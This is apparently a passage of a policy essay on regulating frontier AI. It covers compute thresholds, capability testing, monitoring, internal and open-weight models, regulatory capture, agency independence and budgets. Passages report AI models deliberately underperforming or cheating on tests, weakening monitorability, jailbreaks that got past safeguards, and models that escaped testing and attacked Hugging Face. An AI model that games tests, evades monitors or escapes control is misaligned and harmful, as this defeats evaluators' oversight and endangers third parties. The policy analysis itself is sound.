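One objection is that any standard strict enough to refuse a model will soon be out of date. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the group behind California's IVO law, made this argument while supporting the July FRONTIER Act. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work," he said in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He prefers a market of competing verifiers, which Fathom had hoped to enter. Rep. Sara Jacobs responds to the general worry in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), where she says SAFE is "built to adapt as the technology changes". An agency can revise a test without a new statute, but it must still find a better test, and so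 must a private verifier.

Opponents also fear that approvals would slow American companies and burden startups. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the July FRONTIER bill, responded to the concern about startups by noting that the bill's main duties fall on companies that spend heavily on AI. His response is weaker on speed, because those few companies make the models most customers want. Trahan argued that the bill would protect the public without slowing innovation, which is more plausible for a bill based on audits than for one that requires approval.

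The sponsors of the stricter bills argue mainly from the record of self-regulation. Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself", and Schiff pointed to Congress's failure to regulate social media. In September, ten members of both parties called the recent incidents "warning shots" in a letter to House leaders (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). These are good reasons for binding rules, but they don't favour a licence over FRONTIER's audits and emergency orders, which would also be binding. The further argument for a licence is that a company can't release a model until somebody has examined it, whereas an emergency order requires the government to find and prove the danger, possibly after people have started using the model.

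## Deciding which developers and models are covered, and testing them

Audits, licences and fines affect only the developers that a law covers. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all use training compute to decide which developers to cover, and the three states add a revenue test for most duties. Compute is becoming a poor guide to which models are the most capable.

### Counting the operations

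A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Its training text comes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, so:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴, operations, just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Training one with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶, just above the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in this calculation.

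The formula leaves out post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry estimates that post-training uses 10% to 20% of total training compute. At 20%, the smaller model's total is 9 × 10²⁴ ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, so it crosses the EU's threshold only if post-training counts.

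Other cases are harder to settle. A company may use one model to write training text for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point. It may also use a covered model to discover a better training method, then train a new model that stays below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that lawmakers could settle each case, but that states might do so differently and companies would favour whichever count kept them below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes other ways to stay under a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

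### Why the threshold is failing

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He also published data on the company's training since 2023. Another Anthropic co-founder clarified that the operation count includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026).

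That post's claim is only about most models, and a commenter, Vladimir Nesov, noted that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Anthropic is therefore probably still a covered developer, but duties that apply model by model may miss some of its strong models.

The main cause is better training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that these improvements reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. If that rate continues, a level of ability that took 10²⁶ operations to reach at the end of 2025 would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after that. The computing needed would fall below even the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

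A fixed threshold also catches more models over time, because computing gets cheaper and companies use more of it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. But a higher threshold would exempt more of the models that reach the frontier with less computing.

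The cost to smaller developers is already a political issue. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected in November to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations because it was about 100 times below the leading models. This assumes leading models use about 10²⁷ operations. If Kaplan is right, many strong models use less than ten times the proposed threshold, or even fall below it. Sacks's concern about small companies still makes sense if the duties are expensive, but a much higher threshold would also exempt some large companies' models.

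Compute has one advantage over other triggers because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defended it as a first filter that regulators should update and combine with other measures. Regulators can still use it this way, for example by requiring a company to notify them of a planned large training run.

### Other triggers and how to avoid them

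| Trigger | Main advantage | How a developer could avoid it | What it misses anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Known before training | Leave some computing out of the count | Efficient models |
| Pretraining loss | Reflects better methods as well as more computing | Choose convenient text for the measurement; rely on reinforcement learning | Abilities gained after pretraining |
| Capability tests | Closest to the danger itself | Make the model score low, or test it half-heartedly | Abilities nobody has thought to test |
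| Company revenue | Accountants already check it | Delay sales; move AI work to a separate company | A rich developer with nothing to sell yet |
| Spending on AI research or computing | Covers all of a company's work | Relabel spending; divide it among affiliates | Cheap imitations of expensive models |

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies use it to agree on limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. A law could use the same measure as a trigger.

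*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen about seven times as fast. But the figures come from OpenAI's own code, and other companies use different data, so a regulator would need a common secret test set to compare models across companies.

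Loss also doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data, in which three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan warned that a limit on loss alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which may have its own safety risks.

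Capability tests avoid this problem because they measure the finished model. But a regulator would have to test a model to find out whether it had to be tested, which would be awkward for hundreds of small developers. A cheap screening test could reduce the work. Most tests also stop being useful within a few years or even months, once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Ho and colleagues address this with a statistical method that puts many tests on one scale, so a legal threshold of, say, 150 points could outlast any one test. Somebody would still have to keep adding harder tests and decide how much each should count.

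Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their proposed law would cover companies whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. They expected this threshold to cover five to ten American companies, few enough for a regulator to know well. The law could then address risks that have little to do with any single model, such as theft of training methods or sabotage by an employee.

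Spending is harder to hide than the details of a training run, because banks, shareholders and tax authorities also see it. A law could combine the spending of companies under common control, so that a developer could not avoid the rules by splitting into smaller companies. But dangerous abilities become cheaper to develop as methods improve. If a training run costs $1 billion today and methods improve sixfold a year, a newcomer could match the result for about $170 million next year and $28 million the year after, without reaching a spending threshold of $1 billion.

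The most workable trigger would probably combine company spending with a capability test. Spending would determine who must file reports, keep records and admit inspectors. The capability test would identify the models that need stronger safeguards, including models from companies below the spending threshold. The July FRONTIER Act already combines spending with compute, though it still relies on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify a frontier developer in the first place.

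### What a safety test can establish

When a model breaks into a test network or gives a novice working laboratory advice, evaluators have shown that it can do so. A failure under their test conditions does not show that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions, better tools or more time.

Good behaviour is also hard to prove. An agent that exceeds its instructions in 0.3% of tasks would still have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 test tasks without doing so (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). If it then did a million tasks a day, it would exceed its instructions about 3,000 times a day. This calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble real work and that the agent behaves the same way in both.

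Models may not behave the same way in tests as in use. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a report by Britain's AISI, notes that models could sometimes do worse on purpose when told to, although AISI had no evidence in December 2025 that they did so spontaneously. A developer might exploit this to avoid rules triggered by a model's capabilities. Models also sometimes cheat in tests, and AISI treats the number of cases it has detected as a minimum. Cheating can make a model look more capable at a task than it is, so evaluators have to check how it reached an answer as well as score the answer.

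Tests of safeguards have a similar limit. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. A rule could reasonably require an improvement of that size. But AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested, so a rule requiring unbreakable safeguards would have banned them all.

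### Models that are harder to monitor

Tests before release can't rule out misbehaviour, so developers also monitor their agents while they run. Often a second AI model reads the agent's actions and written reasoning, and can stop an action before it causes harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

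AISI warned in May 2026 that this kind of oversight might become less effective, and has since tracked it when testing unreleased models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) stresses that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, which makes the loss of oversight more serious.

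These findings mean that a regulator shouldn't approve a monitoring system once and assume it will work equally well on the next model, though they don't mean that monitoring has stopped working. A better rule would require developers to test the monitor on every new model, with outsiders secretly adding examples of bad behaviour to see how many it catches. It would also require developers to report any training change that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. The tests still wouldn't show whether the monitor catches kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to add.

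AI's ability to speed up AI research is also hard to measure, which matters for proposals to limit the pace of development. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's latest tests that this ability is improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

### Internal models

The public may never have used the most capable models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's data, identifies three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

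Rules for internal models therefore need to apply from the first internal use and require companies to report regularly to the regulator and host outside evaluators. Companies have begun to accept parts of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides up its computing power. The company also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, wanted it strengthened after its models escaped testing and attacked Hugging Face.

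A developer that gives evaluators access voluntarily can limit what evidence they publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let evaluators see confidential evidence but could remove any of it from the published report. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that publishing it could help competitors. That worry is legitimate, but a law could protect the secret while letting a regulator read the full report, so that the company would no longer decide which officials see the evidence.

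Evaluators also need to know that a company has shown them all of its models. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log everything its chips do and that auditors check the log. In their example, a company would cut capabilities research from 66% of its computing to 20%. They concede that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%.

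Even a 6% error could matter. If the error is 6% of a company's total computing, a company with a million chips could hide the work of 60,000 of them. Assuming each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, those 60,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 48 days.

A company could also record the work honestly but give it a harmless label, such as safety research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would count doubtful cases as capability research, because wrongly counting a harmless project does less damage than missing a dangerous one. This would make cheating harder, but it could discourage some useful safety work.

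### Open-weight models

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards through further training. Ansari finds that such training defeats protections built into the model, although controls run by a hosting platform can survive.

The best available rule is for evaluators to try to train an open-weight model for a dangerous task before publication, then test it as if it had no safeguards. If the model passes, the developer can publish it. If it fails, the developer could offer it through its own servers or publish a less capable version. Unlike a ban, this rule would leave most open-weight models unrestricted.

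The narrower rule also addresses part of the industry's objection. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, describes an open letter that Nvidia organised in July, when the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed after they were criticised for not doing so, but Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, did not. Masnick argues that holding these models back would do more damage to the wider AI industry. Outside researchers rely on open weights to study models without a company's permission, which is a good reason to set a high bar for refusing a release. However, a dangerous model can't be recalled once its weights are published.

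The rule can't control weights that are already public. A regulator also can't foresee every later improvement, because users can connect an old model to better tools or use more computing power for each answer. But it could keep testing popular models and warn likely victims, such as hospitals and software companies, when one becomes more dangerous.

### Foreign models

If a company sells or hosts a foreign model in the country, the government can put the duty on that company, as Thomas proposes for American cloud providers. It can also require cloud companies to verify who is renting large amounts of computing power. Both rules work best against businesses because they have contracts and assets to protect.

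They do little about a criminal who downloads a model or a government that runs its own. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI models. Companies already have commercial technology for 15 of them, but Ansari rated none of the 20 adequate against a capable state running the model itself.

International agreements face the same problem, because many proposals rely on monitoring large data centres. BackslashN calls Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for such plans. At the chip speed assumed above, a secret cluster of 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. After a year of sixfold progress, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in 48 days. Nesov replied that much depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities require, since the largest models may still need more than 10²⁶ operations. Monitoring large data centres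 can therefore slow a rival down, but it can't guarantee much warning, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites each year.

### Computing power at the time of use

Spending more computing on each answer, by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts, can also make it more capable. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of writing a working cyberattack on each attempt, and the attacker can tell when it has succeeded. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A test that allowed only one attempt would greatly understate this risk.

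Training thresholds don't count the computing a model uses to answer. In Ansari's example, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that can use more computing on each answer. Safety tests can also miss this effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes the difficulty of tasks it can solve and how fast the frontier appears to move.

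Evaluators should therefore test each model with several computing budgets, including one as large as a serious attacker could afford, and publish how the score rises with the budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the regulator should treat it as a minimum estimate of the model's ability. The regulator would also have to repeat the tests as computing became cheaper. Cloud companies could check the identity of customers who pay for unusually heavy use, but an attacker could spread the work over many accounts or run an open-weight model on their own computers, and close monitoring of ordinary users would invade their privacy.

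### Where knowledge and legal power are needed

| Problem | What developers must contribute | What requires legal power |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is covered | Records of training and spending | A common definition and the right to inspect the records |
| Testing and monitoring | Models without safeguards, and help in getting their best performance | Compulsory access and protection for evaluators who report bad results |
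| Internal models | Logs of what the models do | A duty to keep honest logs and admit inspectors |
| Open-weight models | Results from attempts to retrain the model for harm | Power to stop publication |
| Foreign models | Cooperation from developers that want to sell in the country | Rules for local sellers and cloud companies; agreements with other governments |
| Computing at use | Data on how ability rises with budget | Identity checks that apply to every large provider |

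Developers' knowledge is hardest to replace in testing, because an evaluator who doesn't know how to draw out a model's full capabilities will underestimate it. Legal power matters most where a company can avoid a rule by keeping a model for internal use, publishing its weights or choosing its own way of counting what the rule measures. A regulator can start with the records and access that the law can compel, and use them to build the expertise it lacks. Developers' help and domestic law can do little about a hostile government's models, so much of the protection would have to come from better defences for likely targets.

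## Lobbying, political control and the capacity to enforce

A regulator can fail even if it has all the legal powers it needs. AI companies may have too much influence over its decisions, a president may direct it for political reasons, or it may have too few staff to check what developers tell it. In the United States, Congress would first have to approve such a regulator.

### Regulatory capture

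Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions shift toward the interests of those it regulates. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as the result of capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence caused it. Under this definition, a company that persuades officials to drop a useless test has not captured them. The public interest condition is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest requires. The experts in the study named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

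In the economist George Stigler's classic theory, established companies want strict rules because these keep out competitors. R Street, a free-market think tank, applies this theory to AI and adds that sincere safety campaigners can shape how lawmakers see a new technology, which gives industry lobbyists an opening to bend the resulting rules in their favour. Ball is less worried, because technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. He expects more pressure from outside the industry, because AI threatens the work of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, and a central regulator would give them one place to ask for protection.

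Later research also counts weak rules, missing rules and poor enforcement as capture. Companies can bring these about by four main routes:

| Route | How it works | Possible remedy | Weakness of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Companies pay lobbyists and fund campaigns | Publish donations and meetings | Donors can hide behind other organisations |
| Staff movement | Officials hope to work for the companies later, or used to | Make officials wait before changing sides | Fewer experts will take the public job |
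| Dependence on companies' information | Officials rely on data and explanations that companies select | Pay for government testers and independent research | Companies still control access to models unless the law compels it |
| Shared outlook | Officials admire the companies' engineers and adopt their view of the problem | Give outside groups a formal role | Those groups often lack technical staff |

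Lobbying is the easiest form of industry influence to measure. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. That year, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry.

Influence through the information companies give officials is harder to see. A former congressional staffer told the researchers that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military, which has all the statistics. *Law Proofing the Future* makes a similar point about lawmakers who know they lack expertise and seek it from the large technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. But a regulator that refuses to talk to developers would write worse rules. The aim is to give officials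 another source to check developers' claims against, as AISI does in Britain.

### What the interviews found

Most of the evidence on capture in AI policy comes from people who observe it. For the 2024 study, Wei held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February of that year. The interviewees were mostly American and included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Wei showed each interviewee a table of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

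In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a route of industry influence. This means steering the debate toward some problems and solutions, for example by publishing voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's, which can become the starting point for a law. Experts named direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in nine. Only four considered donations and gifts an important route at the time.

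Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Those who feared capture mainly expected it to lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one of them dismissed the idea because the billion-dollar cost of a training run is already enough of a barrier.

These results show what informed outsiders worried about, but a route that experts mention often may still have little effect on the law. Developers might also have given a different account. In early 2024, nobody was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose models in the United States, Britain or the EU. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach a harsher conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, calling the companies' control of narrative and regulation a significant threat to the rule of law.

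### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Donations have since become much more important. Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, took opposite sides on AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an affiliated nonprofit, on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

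AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

In the general election, Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and links this to public anger about data centres and jobs. The industry's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races also lost, which suggests that party mattered more to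 voters than a candidate's position on AI.

The networks therefore bought few visible victories, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the spending may still influence legislators it never targets. A state senator considering sponsoring an AI bill in 2027 can see what happened to Bores, and election results don't show how many such bills will go unwritten. Money on the other side doesn't cancel this effect, because a legislator who needs Public First's help to survive an attack also comes to depend on an AI company's support, even if that company favours stricter rules.

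The usual remedy is disclosure, so that voters know who is paying. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke federal disclosure rules. Even if the group is right, a penalty after the election would come too late to tell voters who had paid.

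### Why an AI agency could not be independent

Congress used to protect some agencies from politics by letting the president dismiss their leaders only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended this protection for the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court overruled a 1935 precedent and ruled 6–3 for the president, who had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner.

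The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. It held that the commission uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court. An AI regulator with power to set standards and penalise developers would do at least some of the same things. Federal Reserve governors keep their protection from dismissal because of the bank's history, which a new AI agency would not share.

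The majority saw presidential control as a form of accountability, since voters can hold one president responsible for the whole executive branch. That argument is reasonable for ordinary policy, but it is less reassuring when an official must decide whether a company's model is safe to release while the president is feuding with that company, as Trump was with Anthropic in early 2026.

On 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Gadinis treats the post as a warning, because after *Slaughter* a federal AI regulator would answer to the White House whatever Congress intended. He thinks this is why Amodei, Altman and Musk have all said they want rules but fear the regulator.

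The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) does not settle the position of a body that "exercises no part of the executive power". Congress might be able to give removal protection to the head of an institute that only tests models and publishes the results, but probably not to an official who can also fine a developer or block a model. If courts draw the line there, the protected institute could not fine developers or block models, and the White House could ignore its findings.

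The Congressional Research Service lists procedures that Congress could still use to limit a president's influence. Congress could require Senate confirmation for more officials, a minimum number of members present, or more than a simple majority for important decisions. All of these can slow an agency or stop it from acting.

Suppose an AI commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to act. The president's appointees can't approve a favoured company's model or stop a dangerous one without help from the other party. The president could also dismiss the two opposition members and leave their seats empty, so the commission could never reach four votes. Companies would then have to hold back every new model if the law required licences, but could release anything if it relied on emergency orders. A legislature that adds such a voting rule needs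 to decide which of these outcomes it would prefer.

Members of a private standards board or industry body would have more protection from dismissal, because the president doesn't employ them. But a public official must still approve binding rules, for the same constitutional reasons that apply to a FINRA for AI, and the president can dismiss that official.

### CAISSI and the White House

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. In an Associated Press report of 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two unnamed former officials said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that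 three senior CAISSI officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

CAISSI was already unstable. In April, the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

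Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more attention and money, and The Information's source cited problems with coordination. Both sides could be right, since a tester close to the president can get a quick response to an alarming result, but outsiders will find its reassuring results harder to believe. ABC News describes no altered finding, but outsiders could not detect one as long as the centre publishes nothing.

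Congress could write the centre's duties into law and require it to publish a summary of every test by a fixed date. Some results would help attackers, so the law would need an exception for secrets, which officials could use to hide embarrassing results. A small group in Congress with security clearances could review what they withheld. The centre's staff would still be vulnerable to dismissal. A scholar quoted by the ABA Journal noted that the Court in *Slaughter* made no exception for the civil service rules that protect ordinary federal workers, although other precedents still protect them.

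### Bills that Congress did not pass

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so a federal AI law needs support from both parties. Individual proposals have had that support. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes how Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill to test advanced models, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." But no bill had enough support to reach the floor, and the House left in September for a recess that lasted until after the election.

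Congress is far from passing rules for AI partly because its members disagree over pre-emption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. Many developers and Republicans want a single national standard. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. A strong federal standard might win her support but lose Republicans who want companies to take the lead, while a weak one would win over those Republicans but not her.

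Legislators have tried to narrow the conflict by overriding state laws only for a few years, or only on the subjects that the federal law covers. A time limit only postpones the argument, and companies may spend those years lobbying to make the override permanent. Leaving stronger state laws in place, as the three current proposals do, removes Democrats' objection but also the main benefit that industry hoped to gain from a federal law.

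John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, got an AI accountability bill through committee in the previous Congress, but it never became law. In September, Thune was working with Klobuchar on a successor but said he didn't know whether it would get "any traction", even though as majority leader he has more control than anyone over what the Senate votes on.

Some senators tried a shortcut called unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once if nobody objects. John Kennedy, a Republican, failed to get his AI Emergency Button Act through this way in mid-September, as Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. On 29 September, the day of the accord, one Republican senator's objection stopped a bill by the Democrat Mark Warner that would have made government review of models mandatory.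 Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reports that Warner will keep trying. One objection can block this route even if most senators support a bill, and its supporters then need the leadership to give them time for an ordinary vote.

On the same day, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that wider negotiations had stalled. The committees will have to start again when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has privately suggested that a Democratic House should set up a bipartisan select committee on AI. This could spare a bill's sponsors from negotiating with several committees that each claim part of the subject. But select committees usually only investigate and recommend, so the other committees might still have to approve any bill.

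### Budgets and pay

A law would also need people to enforce it. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $10 million of revenue about every 80 minutes, and the equivalent of the British budget, roughly $80 million, in a little over ten hours.

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year. At that rate, CAISSI's whole budget would pay for ten engineers, with nothing left for computers, offices or other staff. The staff of 300 that he considers for an industry body would cost 30 times CAISSI's budget. Government can pay less than the companies because some people value public service, but the gap is now very large, and an engineer who accepts a tenth of the market salary may not stay long.

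Computing is a smaller part of the cost for some tests. AISI's Zero Energy range took five months to build, but a typical successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 to run. By contrast, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing, so CAISSI could pay for at most 25 like it a year, even if it did nothing else.

Stronger legal powers increase the need for staff. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and access to models, but the documents are useful only if its staff have time to read them and know enough to notice what is missing. Each company that rejects the EU's code of practice, as Meta did, adds to the workload. A large company could also send the office more material than it can examine.

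Developers could pay for their own oversight through fees, as New York requires. Fees protect an agency from annual budget fights in the legislature, but they also make its income depend on the industry's size and goodwill. Officials may then hesitate to restrict a company that pays a large share of their budget. A fixed charge set by law reduces that danger. Some experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described a riskier solution, in which companies fund technical posts inside government. A former congressional staffer said that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This could be because experts recognise impractical ideas, or because they share the outlook of the industry that trained or paid them.

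Some companies also want a better-funded regulator. OpenAI, for example, has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. A developer benefits from a competent tester if a good result reassures customers, and an incompetent tester might block its model by mistake. The developer is probably less interested in paying for inspections of its internal work.

### Competition with China

Opponents of strict rules often argue that such rules would give China the lead in AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that companies could regulate themselves, and that with a moratorium on AI development "we will lose our edge to China". Trump wrote that China's president had promised not to stand in AI's way. The interviewees in the 2024 study had already heard companies use an "AI arms race" as a reason to avoid regulation, though the argument could be correct even if it serves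 those companies' interests.

The argument that American rules would put the country's AI developers at a disadvantage to Chinese ones is correct only if the rules would slow American developers by enough to matter and Chinese developers would avoid similar delays. The second condition is only partly true. China regulates AI and has promised more legislation, but its current measures exempt research and internal use, so they probably do little to slow the development of more capable models.

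Whether the first claim is true depends on the rule. Suppose American companies release models six months (an invented figure) before their Chinese rivals produce equally capable ones, and that China's pace doesn't change.

| American rule | American lead in released models |
|---|---|
| No delay | 6 months |
| One-month review of each release | 5 months |
| Three-month review of each release | 3 months |
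| One-year halt to development that China does not join | None; China leads by 6 months |

A review delays each model's release once. If the developer keeps working on the next model in the meantime, the delays don't add up, and the government can use the finished model for defence while the public waits. A halt to development sets the developer back much more because the work itself stops. Johnson's argument is strong against a moratorium that only the United States observes, but much weaker against a short review. The Trump administration itself held up Fable for 18 days.

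The table may understate how much a review sets a company back. A company that sells its model later has less money for the next one, and engineers who answer an examiner's questions aren't doing research. A regulator with ten engineers would also struggle to finish in a month. But some rules protect the lead. If Chinese spies stole the weights of the best American model, the six-month lead would disappear at once, and requiring companies to secure those weights makes such a theft less likely.

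The United States could reduce the disadvantage by agreeing on common limits with China, but each government would need to detect secret training runs, which is becoming harder as methods improve. A law could also shorten a review when evaluators confirm that a foreign model already has the ability in question. Anthropic made a similar argument in June by showing that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could produce the same exploit as Fable. But developers would have a reason to exaggerate what their rivals can do, and American evaluators can test a Chinese model only if its developer has released it.
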